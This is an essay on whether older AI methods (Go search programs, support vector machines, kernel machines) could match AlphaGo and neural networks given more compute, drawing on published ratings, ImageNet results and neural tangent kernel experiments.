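In chess, counting the pieces gives a good indication of who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, and giving some up in one corner can be worth it for a gain elsewhere. Eric Jang, a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explained to Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, that no single move earns a reward a program could count, and that the winner becomes certain only near the end. Human players stop dozens of moves earlier because both can see, for example, that a surrounded group cannot survive. A hand-written formula would have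 to determine whether each group on the board can survive, which can require a long search for every group.

Alpha-beta search had beaten the best humans at chess, checkers and othello, but it never worked well in Go. Small neural networks trained to evaluate Go positions reached only a weak beginner's level on small boards.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced a search that needs no evaluation function, in his program Crazy Stone. To judge a position, the program runs many playouts, in which it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides, and uses the share of wins as the score. The same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a rule for dividing the playouts among the possible moves. The program MoGo soon adopted it.

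The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. In every round the program walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Q is the share of playouts won so far after that move, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c sets how much the program explores. When the program reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, runs a playout from there, and updates the record of every position along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most.

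Suppose c is 1, and the program has won six of ten playouts with move A and one of two with move B. A scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and B scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so B gets the next playout even though it has done worse. After 1,000 playouts of A and 200 of B at the same win rates, the scores are 0.68 and 0.69. By then most of the playouts have gone to the better move, but the program still tries the other one.

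With unlimited playouts this search converges on perfect play, so in principle it has no performance ceiling. The important measure is how fast it improves with more playouts, and Grace collected two sets of data on this. In 2011, Pachi's developers varied the open-source program's number of playouts per move and rated each setting against another Go program. A 2008 project ran a similar test on MoGo, then one of the best programs, and on the much weaker FatMan. MoGo with 64 playouts was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, so the better program needed a sixteenth as many playouts at that level.

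All three programs gained about 100 Elo points per doubling, though each doubling added less than the one before. A sixfold speedup was worth about 260 points in the middle of the range but considerably less near the top. Pachi gained even less on computer clusters without fast shared memory.

### AlphaGo against the older programs

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of deep neural network. A policy network gives each move a probability, and the search favours moves with a high one. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. A value network estimates who will win, and AlphaGo averages its estimate with the result of a quick playout.

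The value network was harder to train. When trained on positions from complete human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore had a policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training set. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playouts by the strong policy network and used 15,000 times less computation.

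Silver and colleagues then held a tournament in which every program had about five seconds of computing time per move. AlphaGo ran on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and won 494 of 495 games. Its rating was about 2,890, close to that of Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion. The table gives the approximate ratings of the older programs. The last two columns, calculated from those ratings, show how much more compute each program would have needed if every doubling added 100 or 50 points.

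| Program | Rating | Points behind AlphaGo | Extra compute at 100 points per doubling | Extra compute at 50 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,930 | 960 | 800 times | 600,000 times |
| Zen | 1,890 | 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Pachi | 1,300 | 1,590 | 60,000 times | 4 billion times |
| Fuego | 1,150 | 1,740 | 170,000 times | 30 billion times |
| GNU Go | 430 | 2,460 | no measured rate | no measured rate |

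The rate of 100 points per doubling of hardware comes from Grace's measurements, and the lower rate comes from AlphaGo. DeepMind built a version of AlphaGo that ran on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, roughly 22 to 25 times the hardware of the single-machine version, and it won 77% of its games against that version. This equals a lead of about 210 points, or a little under 50 per doubling. An older program would have to pass through the same range of strength to catch up, and it seems unlikely that its search would gain more from extra hardware in that range than AlphaGo's did.

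So a factor of 800 is close to a best case for Crazy Stone, and the true factor could be well above 600,000. If the gain fell to 30 points per doubling, as it did for Stockfish 8 in chess, the factor would be about four billion. Nobody has measured playout programs with anywhere near this much computing power. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, as Rebel's was in chess, because AlphaGo lost only one game. To make the games closer, DeepMind let the older programs start with four free moves. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, so the gaps were certainly large.

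The gain may also shrink, because if the quick moves in a playout regularly mishandle some situation, more playouts only give a more precise estimate of the wrong answer. The program corrects the error when its search tree grows deep enough to cover the situation, which in Go can require searching many moves ahead.

### The two Go tests taken literally

GNU Go is the program in the tournament closest to Kosoy's example, because its search methods predate Monte Carlo tree search. It isn't a pure alpha-beta program, since it relies heavily on patterns and small local searches, and nobody seems to have measured how much it would gain from each extra level of full-board search. As a rough estimate, suppose each level were worth 200 points, as in the chess experiments of the 1970s at club strength. GNU Go would then need about 12 more levels to make up 2,460 points. At 16 times the compute per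 level, that would take nearly 10¹⁵ times as much compute. This estimate assumes perfect move ordering, no diminishing returns, and an evaluation good enough to benefit from depth. All three assumptions favor the old method, so Kosoy was right that no "not-crazy" compute advantage would be enough.

Yudkowsky's multiple of 8 to 16 applies to any method known in 2006, perhaps including the first Monte Carlo programs. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone (one amateur rank) a year over three decades, and that hardware could account for around half of this. A rank is worth about 230 points on the AlphaGo tournament's scale, so better software added about 115 points a year. If each doubling of compute adds 100 points, the software gains were equivalent to slightly more than one doubling a year, much faster than Cotra's rate of one doubling every two to three years.

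On those figures, nine years of software progress added about 1,000 points between the programs of 2006 and the version of Crazy Stone that AlphaGo beat. A 2006 program on the same hardware would then be roughly 2,000 points behind AlphaGo. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings of computing power, or about a million times as much.

The backtest gives the older programs more extra compute than its multiple suggests, because the multiple applies to AlphaGo's compute and the older programs ran without GPUs. If AlphaGo's GPUs count as another factor of 100, the allowance rises to 1,600 times. That would have been enough for Crazy Stone in the best case, but far too little for its ancestor. The estimate of a million combines several rating scales and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but the error would have to be much larger for a multiple of 8 to 16 to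 be enough.

### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

Silver and colleagues also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Without the value network, the program's rating fell from about 2,890 to about 2,420. Without playouts it fell to about 2,180, which was still above every older program, and without the policy network it fell to about 2,080. With neither network, the search and its playouts rated about 1,460. The policy network alone, playing the move it ranked highest with no search, rated about 1,520.

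The networks together therefore added about 1,400 points on the same machine. Not all of this gain is efficiency, because the comparison holds the hardware fixed rather than the amount of arithmetic performed. Without the networks, the GPUs were idle and the program could not use most of the machine's computing power, which fits Xu's model.

Even a weak neural network trained to choose moves could beat a strong search program. A version of AlphaGo's policy network that had improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 playouts per move. The network took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate a position, while the simple pattern-based policy that AlphaGo used in its playouts took 2 microseconds to choose a move. A program could choose about 1,500 playout moves in the time of one network evaluation, but the network was still the better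 use of computing time.

### Training compute and playing compute

The networks needed little computing during a game because DeepMind had trained them beforehand. Training the first policy network took 50 GPUs around three weeks, or about 90 million GPU-seconds. In the tournament, AlphaGo used 8 GPUs for five seconds per move, or 40 GPU-seconds. If Crazy Stone could have used all that training computation in a single game in which it chose about 125 moves, it would have had around 18,000 times as much computation per move as AlphaGo. That is 14 doublings beyond AlphaGo's level, worth 1,400 points at the early rate and 700 at the later one. Crazy Stone might just have caught up for that one game, but AlphaGo could use the same training in every later game.

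AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without human games, relied even more on training. The blog analysis *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) uses the length of the training run to estimate that it took about 2,000 processors, and points out that this number is more important than the four specialised processors (TPUs) used in matches, which the press wrote about. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take 500 million seconds, or close to 6,000 days. DeepMind did this in three days, so it must have had around 2,000 processors running in parallel.

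In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and compute used during play. He used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because programs can learn small Hex boards with little compute. He trained many AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and varied how much each one searched during play. For the same playing strength, ten times more training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single position.

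If the trade holds over two steps, a hundred times more training replaces about 225 times more search. The developer of a learning program can therefore choose the mix that takes less total compute, which usually means more training if the program will play many games. GNU Go's developers could use extra compute only for search, because people had written the program's rules and patterns by hand. Some playout programs could also use it for training, since they learned weights for simple patterns from human games. But such small models soon learn all they can, so more training would not have made them match AlphaGo's policy network.

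Among programs that do learn from self-play, compute and better algorithms can substitute for each other much more easily. Jang told Patel that KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released around 2020, cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. The older method could presumably get a similar result with 40 times as much compute. Jang was not certain that KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so the factor is approximate.

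Jang also said that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs "a few thousand dollars of rented compute", with language models writing much of the code. His own program is not yet good evidence for that price. He reports in *AutoGo*, the project's public code, that his best model "plays OK but has some bugs". It misjudges which groups are alive, and he blames the scoring rules he used in training.

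### Alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation

AlphaGo changed the evaluation but kept a search that had already replaced alpha-beta in Go, so it leaves open whether alpha-beta was a poor choice for Go or had only lacked a good evaluation. In 2017, the developer of HiraBot, a Japanese Go program, tried alpha-beta with neural networks. *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017), a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, reports the results. The program used plain alpha-beta search without playouts, and a value network scored the positions at the end of each line of search. A policy network picked eight moves to consider at the first level and four at each later level.

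The opponent was the same policy network without any search:

| Levels searched | Share of games won | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 40 |
| 2 | 70% | 148 |
| 3 | 78% | 218 |
| 4 | 90% | 374 |
| 5 | 90% | 374 |
| 6 | 96% | 556 |

Searching six levels deep took about one second per move on a desktop computer. With 250 moves at each level, a full search to that depth would cover 250⁶ lines, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. The policy network reduced this to 8 × 4⁵, or 8,192, before any alpha-beta pruning. Searching deeper evidently helped in Go once the program had learned which moves to consider and how to score the resulting positions. The test doesn't show how the program would do against the best programs of its time, and a match against part of itself probably exaggerates the gain.

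The programmers on the list disagreed about how much the choice of search mattered. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the program Leela, asked whether the two methods explored very different trees. He thought an alpha-beta search that spends little time on unlikely moves might behave much like a Monte Carlo tree search that follows its policy network closely. He was more worried about dropping moves altogether. In one position, Leela's policy network gave three moves a combined probability of 99.97%, and the winning move was not one of them, so the search would not have tried it for a long time. Brian Sheppard suggested reducing the depth for unlikely moves, as chess engines do, although he suspected that this would hurt more in Go, where tactics take longer to play out. Pascutto doubted that Go differed from chess in this way.

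Pascutto also reported that playouts still made his program stronger, and that the developers of Zen had found the same. Wu worked through one of Leela's lost games to see why. In one position, the playouts gave White about a 60% chance of winning although Black had already won, partly because they let Black fill in his own safe territory. In a variation Wu set up from the same game, the value network gave White 90% and the playouts gave 3% to 10%, and this time the playouts were right. The whole game depended on whether one large group survived. Wu suspected that the network was scoring a small chance of a huge gain as a comfortable lead, when White would lose most of the time. Such mistakes come from the evaluation, so an alpha-beta search using the same network would make them too.

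Outside Go, Quentin Cohen-Solal and Tristan Cazenave described a program in *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) that used a form of minimax, the family of searches that includes alpha-beta, both to play and to generate the games it learned from. The program learned only to evaluate positions and had no policy network to suggest moves. On several board games, it was competitive with programs that followed AlphaZero's method.

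## Support vector machines on images

Kosoy's second test concerns support vector machines (SVMs). An old chess or Go program can always use extra compute to look further ahead, but an SVM learns to classify images by solving a single mathematical problem, and once that is solved there is nothing left to calculate. Neural networks displaced SVMs in image classification in 2012, and a shortage of compute explains little of that change.

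### Kernels and margins

A kernel is a fixed formula K(x, z) for the similarity of two inputs. The Laplace kernel, for example, is

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ ÷ σ)

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between two pictures, treated as lists of numbers, and σ sets how slowly similarity fades with distance. Identical pictures have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0. A kernel machine keeps its n training examples and gives a new picture x the score

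f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ) + b

Training sets the weights α and the constant b. A positive score puts the picture in one class and a negative score in the other.

Suppose the training set has two cats and a dog. The cats have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The first cat has a similarity of 0.2 to the dog, and the second has a similarity of 0.05. The SVM must give each cat a score of at least +1 and the dog a score of −1 or less. Many sets of weights do this, and the SVM selects the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the classes. The weights are 1.25 for the first cat, −1.25 for the dog and 0 for the second cat, with b = 0. The first cat scores 1.25 × 1 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 1, and the dog scores −1. The second cat scores 1.25 × 0.9 − 1.25 × 0.05 = 1.06, which is outside the strip, so the classifier doesn't use it. The other two are the support vectors that give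 the method its name. A new picture with a similarity of 0.7 to the first cat and 0.4 to the dog scores 1.25 × 0.7 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.375, so the SVM classifies it as a cat.

Real classes overlap, so an SVM has to trade a wide margin against some mistakes. The simplest kind is the linear SVM, which has one weight for each number in the input and scores x as w·x + b. Lin, Lv and colleagues, in *Large-scale Image Classification*, give its cost for one training example as

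(λ ÷ 2)‖w‖² + max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the true class. The first term is small when the margin is wide. The second is zero for an example on the right side of the strip and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Both terms curve upwards like a bowl or are flat, so their sum has one lowest value and no lesser valleys where a solver could get stuck. Kernel SVMs have the same property.

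This settles part of Kosoy's test without an experiment. If the pictures, the kernel and λ stay the same, a thousand times more compute only produces the same classifier sooner. Performance therefore has a strict ceiling, and Yudkowsky's remark that SVMs stop improving past some point is true for a fixed dataset. Extra compute helps only if it allows a change such as more examples, a better kernel, or a better description of the pictures.

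Kosoy held the training data fixed, which rules out adding new examples. A computer can partly get around this by making altered copies of the existing pictures. In *Toward Large Kernel Models*, Abedsoltan, Belkin and Pandit (2023) cropped, flipped and blended pictures or added noise to them, and their kernel machines became noticeably more accurate. They turned one set of 60,000 clothing pictures into 120 million training examples. Neural networks benefit from the same technique, so it doesn't obviously help SVMs catch up.

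### The cost of an exact solution

Support vector machines could still have reached high accuracy with enough computing power, but in 2010 nobody could test this on a large dataset because it took too much computation. The important dataset was the part of ImageNet that an annual contest used, which had about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

The cost is easiest to work out for a close relative of the SVM that penalises squared errors. Its weights are the solution of a system of linear equations,

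(K + λI)α = y

where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training pictures, I is the identity matrix and y lists the correct answers. For n = 1.28 million:

- The table has n² entries, or about 1.6 × 10¹². At 4 bytes each, they take up 6.6 terabytes.
- Solving the equations exactly takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. A computer that did 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption would need some 35 minutes.

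One factorisation of the table serves all 1,000 categories, since only y changes between them. Filling the table takes less computation than solving the equations. If each picture consists of 150,000 numbers, filling the table takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ multiplications.

Lin and colleagues called kernel methods "prohibitively expensive" for ImageNet, which was true on their equipment. Their standard machine had eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, about one four-hundredth of what the table needs. At an optimistic 10¹¹ operations a second, it would have taken eight months to solve the equations. Today, the table would fit in the combined memory of about 80 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The real calculation would take longer than 35 minutes, because it needs more precise arithmetic than GPUs use at top speed and the GPUs would spend time exchanging data. But even if it took a hundred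 times longer, it would finish in under three days. These computing demands explain why nobody trained this classifier in 2010, but not why SVMs have not returned since.

### The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2012

The contestants avoided the table by using linear SVMs, for which training computation grows in proportion to n. A linear SVM is also a kernel machine, but its measure of similarity, the product x·z, is crude for raw pixels. The contestants therefore used their knowledge of images to design the features, the numbers that describe each picture to the classifier.

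Lin and colleagues, at the company NEC and two universities, won in 2010. Their program cut each picture into overlapping patches 16, 24 or 32 pixels wide. It described each patch with two hand-designed formulas, one for edge directions and one for texture. It then compared each patch with a codebook of typical patches, recorded the match or the difference, and combined the results over regions of the picture. The final description of each picture had 82,000 to 262,000 numbers. The team made six such descriptions, trained 1,000 linear SVMs on each (one per category), and added up their scores.

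The team from Xerox's European research centre used a similar idea called Fisher vectors. The program first fits a statistical model to patches from many pictures. The model is in effect a set of typical patches with a typical spread around each. For a new picture, the program records how the average and spread of the patches near each typical one differ from the model's. A linear SVM then uses the resulting list of numbers to classify the picture.

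The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the right category was not among the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' account, records these results:

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Coded patches, linear SVMs | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Xerox | Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 33.6% |
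| 2011 | Xerox | Compressed Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| 2012 | University of Oxford | Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 27.0% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Deep neural network | 16.4% |

The University of Tokyo came second in 2012, almost ten points behind. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) also lists an AlexNet entry with 15.3% error that was trained on additional ImageNet images, but the 16.4% entry used no extra data.

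The contest data changed somewhat between years, so small differences across years mean little. Comparing both methods on the 2010 data avoids this problem. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) reports top-5 errors on the 2010 test set of 17.0% for AlexNet, 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for a later system with Fisher vectors and linear SVMs. With only one guess allowed, the errors were 37.5%, 47.1% and 45.7%, respectively.

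The winners of 2010 and 2012 had broadly similar amounts of arithmetic available, so AlexNet's advantage did not come from vastly more compute. Lin and colleagues, who won in 2010, trained their SVMs in a week on 12 eight-core machines. At 10¹¹ operations a second per machine, that is at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Computing the features took another 6 hours to 2 days on 20 machines for each of the six descriptions, which could have added up to 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations at their peak speed. Neither system ran at peak speed, so these figures are all upper limits, and the true ratio could easily differ by a factor of several. The organisers' account gives no compute figures for the Fisher-vector entries. An exact kernel solution would have required about as much arithmetic as AlexNet's training, but memory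 would have been the harder obstacle.

AlexNet used nearly all of its compute to learn 60 million parameters, including the ones that turn pixels into features, while the NEC system used a large part of its compute to apply formulas that its designers had already fixed.

Neural networks then improved quickly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, against about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then dropped the classification contest. Later systems got more than 90% of pictures right with a single guess, but the leading ones also learned from very large collections of outside pictures, which Kosoy's condition excludes. The fair target for an SVM is therefore around 2% rather than AlexNet's 16.4%.

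Compute and better algorithms do seem fairly interchangeable within this later period. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better algorithms contributed about as much as more compute to progress on ImageNet, mostly by reducing the compute needed for a given result. They based their model on scaling laws for neural networks, so their estimate can't be extended to the period before the change of method in 2012.

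### Whether better features could have kept up

Hand-designed features might have kept improving after 2012 if most entrants had not switched to neural networks the following year. The contest record is too short to rule this out. The best error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and Xerox's own error fell by almost 8. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that Fisher-vector methods kept performing strongly up to 2014.

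But progress was already weak before most researchers left. In 2012 the best Fisher-vector entry did no better than the 2011 winner, and Xerox's error rose slightly, to 27.1%. If the old methods had kept cutting their error by 2.4 points a year from 25.8%, they would have matched AlexNet in about 2015, when the winning neural network had an error of 3.57%. One year's gain is weak evidence of a trend, but the old methods would have had to improve much faster than that to keep up with neural networks.

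More compute allows a larger codebook or a finer grid of patches, but somebody still has to think of the formula that describes a patch. Improvement therefore depended mainly on people's work rather than on compute, as it did with the hand-made evaluation in chess.

### Kernel machines with modern solvers

Researchers have since found ways to train kernel machines with much less computation, which makes it possible to test what extra compute achieves. Two fairly old approximations are *random features* and the *Nyström* method. Random features replace the kernel with a list of randomly chosen functions of each picture, such that the dot product of two lists roughly equals the similarity K(x, z). A linear classifier then uses these lists to classify the pictures. The Nyström method keeps the kernel but compares each new picture with only p of the training examples, called centres, instead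 of all n. Abedsoltan and colleagues mention that specialists generally think Nyström works better. Both methods get closer to the exact kernel machine as the number of random functions or centres grows, so they reduce the compute needed to approach its performance limit but don't raise that limit.

EigenPro, a series of solvers from Mikhail Belkin's research group, never stores the full table. It corrects the weights after each small batch of pictures and shrinks the corrections in the few directions where they would otherwise overshoot, so it can take larger steps. The third version, in 2023, let users choose the number of centres and the number of training pictures separately. It handled a million centres and five million pictures, but after every batch it had to convert its corrections back into weights on the chosen centres. In *Fast training of large kernel models with delayed projections*,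 Abedsoltan, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this slow conversion only once for many batches. With 512,000 centres on ImageNet, this cut the training time on one GPU from about 43 days to 3 hours.

The saving grows with the size of the model, so in terms of f(C) the improvement is scale-dependent. On CIFAR-5M, a dataset of small images, the new solver was 15 times faster than its predecessor with 64,000 centres and more than 500 times faster with a million. The older solver can still match every result if it runs long enough, because both solve for the same optimum.

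The accuracy of the resulting classifiers is less impressive. CIFAR-5M contains about six million computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of object, in the style of the older, much smaller CIFAR-10. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained Laplace kernel machines on the pictures themselves and, separately, on features from MobileNetV2, a neural network already trained to recognise other pictures. Each training run made a single pass through the data.

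| Centres | Accuracy on the pictures themselves | Accuracy on network features |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 128,000 | 70.9% | 88.3% |
| 256,000 | 71.8% | 88.6% |
| 512,000 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 1 million | 73.8% | 88.7% |

Without network features, each of the last three doublings in the number of centres added about one percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, the kernel machine would need about 15 more doublings, or some 30,000 times as many centres, to match the version with network features. But the exact solution uses each training picture as a centre, and there are only six million pictures. That allows between two and three more doublings, which would raise accuracy to roughly 76%. Further passes through the data might help, but probably wouldn't add the remaining 12 points.

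More pictures help considerably more than more compute alone. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 centres, the same kind of machine got 52.7% right. On CIFAR-5M, with about a hundred times as many pictures and centres, accuracy was 21 points higher, although the test pictures were different. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that pictures and centres have to grow together, because with a fixed number of centres, accuracy levels off once the pictures far outnumber them. The old method would still improve if the data grew with the compute, but Kosoy's condition does not allow the data to grow.

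The features make a larger difference than either. On CIFAR-10, a kernel machine with only 100 centres classified 82.7% of images correctly when it used MobileNetV2's features, 30 percentage points more than the one with 10,000 centres and no network. Part of that lead comes from the images MobileNetV2 was trained on, so the comparison doesn't meet the condition of equal data.

An earlier result on ImageNet itself largely avoids that problem. *Kernel machines that adapt to GPUs for effective large batch training* (2018) describes a kernel machine that trained on features of all 1.3 million pictures in 40 minutes on one GPU. The features came from Inception-ResNet-v2, a neural network trained on ImageNet. The kernel machine's error was 20.6%, against 19.9% for the network on its own. Kernel machines can therefore separate 1,000 categories almost as well as a neural network's final layers when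 given the network's features. However, they cannot discover such features with a fixed similarity formula, however long the solver runs.

The Laplace kernel is a weak test of how well the old method can do with a fixed formula, because it treats a picture as a list of numbers and ignores which pixels are neighbours. Since 2018 researchers have derived kernels from the structure of neural networks, and these do much better on small pictures.

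## Kernels built from neural networks

Convolutional neural networks such as AlexNet apply the same small filters at every position in an image and combine the results over several layers. The newer kernels build this structure into a fixed similarity formula. This gives the old method its best chance on Kosoy's test, since the formula includes much of what people have learned about designing networks.

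### The neural tangent kernel

A network gives the output f(x) for a picture x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change for a slight change in each parameter alone.

1. The network trains on a picture z, and its output is too low by e. Training moves the parameters by ηe∇f(z), where η is a small step size.
2. This also moves the output for any other picture x, by about ηe × K(x, z), where K(x, z) = ∇f(x)·∇f(z).
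3. K is therefore a measure of similarity. It gives the extent to which training on z carries over to x.
4. In an ordinary network, the parameters move far enough to change the gradients, so K changes too. The network learns which pictures to treat as alike, which is a form of feature learning.
5. In an extremely wide network, each parameter hardly moves. K keeps its starting value, and the training gives the same result as a kernel machine with the formula K.

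A toy network with m hidden units shows why width has this effect:

f(x) = (a₁w₁x + … + aₘwₘx) ÷ √m

The network's gradients give K(x, z) = xz × (average of a² + average of w²). If the parameters start at random values whose squares average 1, K is very close to 2xz in a wide network. Training moves each parameter by an amount proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of units, or about a thousandth for a million units. Together these changes can correct the output, but they barely change the averages, and therefore K.

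The limiting formula is the neural tangent kernel. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a wide enough network without convolutions makes nearly the same predictions as this kernel. They also found an efficient way to calculate the convolutional version layer by layer, without building the infinite network. A simpler, related kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. The network's design determines both formulas before training starts. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, points out that such a kernel cannot learn a representation of the data.

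### Accuracy and cost on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues compared their kernels with ordinary networks of the same design, using the 50,000 small training pictures of CIFAR-10, without altered copies of the pictures or the usual training aids. With a plain three-layer design, the kernel's accuracy was 64.5% and the network's was 60.0%. With 21 layers, the network rose to 75.6%, while the kernel stayed about the same at 64.1%. A design that averages over all positions near the end improved both, and the best kernel reached 77.4%, compared with 82.9% for the matching network.

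Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, explained that the averaging helped because it is equivalent to training on every shifted copy of each picture, including unrealistic ones in which half an animal moves off the right edge and reappears on the left. They restricted the shifts, added mirror images, and reached 82.2% accuracy. They then cut 2,048 random patches from the training pictures and used them as filters before applying the kernel, which raised accuracy to 88.9%, about the level of AlexNet. Calculating the similarities took around 1,000 GPU-hours per dataset. Their classifier was a relative of the support vector machine (SVM) that uses squared error, and they found that an actual SVM did significantly worse with these kernels.

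In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) built kernels from three simple operations, which correspond to a network's filters, averaging, and removal of negative values. They reached 88.2% accuracy directly from the pixels, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary Gaussian kernel. Better network designs also gave better kernels. But at all three depths they tried, the trained network beat its kernel by three to four percentage points.

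Altered copies of the training pictures widened the neural networks' lead. A network can train on new copies with almost no extra computation, but a kernel machine has to treat each copy as another training picture. Shankar and colleagues calculate that with 100 copies of each picture, the table of similarities is 10,000 times larger and solving the equations may take a million times longer. They had only enough computing power to add mirror images.

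Three years later, in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines and expanded CIFAR-10 twentyfold, to a million images. They reached 91.2% accuracy, the best published result for a pure kernel at the time.

| Experiment | Training pictures | Kernel accuracy | Network accuracy | Kernel's errors per network error |
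|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Originals | 77.4% | 82.9% | 1.3 |
| Shankar and colleagues | Originals | 88.2% | 91.2% | 1.3 |
| Shankar and colleagues | With mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% | 1.5 |
| Adlam and colleagues | With many altered copies | 91.2% | 96.0% | 2.2 |

The last row is a looser match than the others, because the network result comes from the 2020 experiments and the pictures were altered differently for the kernel and the network. Between the first row and the last, the kernels' error fell from 22.6% to 8.8%, while the networks' fell from 17.1% to 4.0%. The gap in percentage points held roughly steady, but the kernel went from making a third more errors than the network to making more than twice as many.

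Extra compute helped the kernels. A simple kernel for CIFAR-10 takes less than a GPU-minute and has an error of around 40%. The convolutional kernel takes about 300 GPU-hours, some 18,000 times as much, and has an error of around 10%. However, the simple kernel could not have used that extra compute.

The computation needed also rises very steeply. A million pictures form 400 times as many pairs as 50,000, so the table for the 91.2% result should take something like 100,000 GPU-hours. For ImageNet, each comparison would take 7⁴, or 2,401, times as much computation as for CIFAR-10, because the pictures are seven times as wide and as high and the kernel compares every pixel of one picture with every pixel of the other. There would also be about 650 times as many pairs. Multiplying CIFAR-10's 300 GPU-hours by both factors gives nearly 500 million GPU-hours, or more than six months on 100,000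 GPUs of the kind used in 2023. AlexNet took fewer than 300 GPU-hours on much slower chips. A company with one of the largest clusters could perhaps compute the ImageNet kernel, but the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect it to beat a neural network.

Adlam and colleagues tested their kernel on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 smaller pictures in 200 categories. Its accuracy was 44.7%. Two modern networks, also trained without altered copies of the pictures, had scored 43.1% and 45.4%, so the kernel was competitive with networks that lacked one of their main advantages.

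### Whether more data closes the gap

Kosoy's test holds the data fixed, but if more data closed the gap, that would still count in the old method's favor. Adlam and colleagues trained kernels on up to five million of the computer-generated pictures in CIFAR-5M, for which the table of similarities filled about 100 terabytes. The error kept falling steadily as the data grew. Their best convolutional kernel, trained on 1.6 million pictures, reached 89.5% accuracy, while a trained network called ResNet-18 had reached 89.4% in another study. This is the best single result for kernels, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the network had a different design and other researchers had trained it.

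Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, ran a controlled comparison of a convolutional network and its own neural tangent kernel on an easier task, telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M. They trained both on growing numbers of pictures, n, and fitted the error to n^(−β). β was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the kernel.

The gap is larger than it looks, and it grows with scale in both data and compute. To halve its error, the network needs about 10 times as many pictures (2^(1/0.307)), and the kernel needs about 26 times as many (2^(1/0.213)). If the network's data grows by a factor of 1,000, the kernel's must grow by a factor of about 21,000 (1,000^(0.307/0.213)) to reduce its error by the same proportion. The kernel's table grows with the square of the number of pictures, so each halving of its error multiplies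 the computation for the table by almost 700.

Two further experiments suggest that feature learning is the cause. Vyas and colleagues made the network wider while keeping the training set at 4,000 pictures. Its performance improved at first, then worsened toward the kernel's, as the theory predicts for a network whose features stop changing. They also trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million pictures, took the similarity formula K from the end of each network's training, and used it in a kernel machine trained on only 500 pictures. The more pictures the network had trained on, the better its formula worked. A formula taken from the start of training does not improve with more data.

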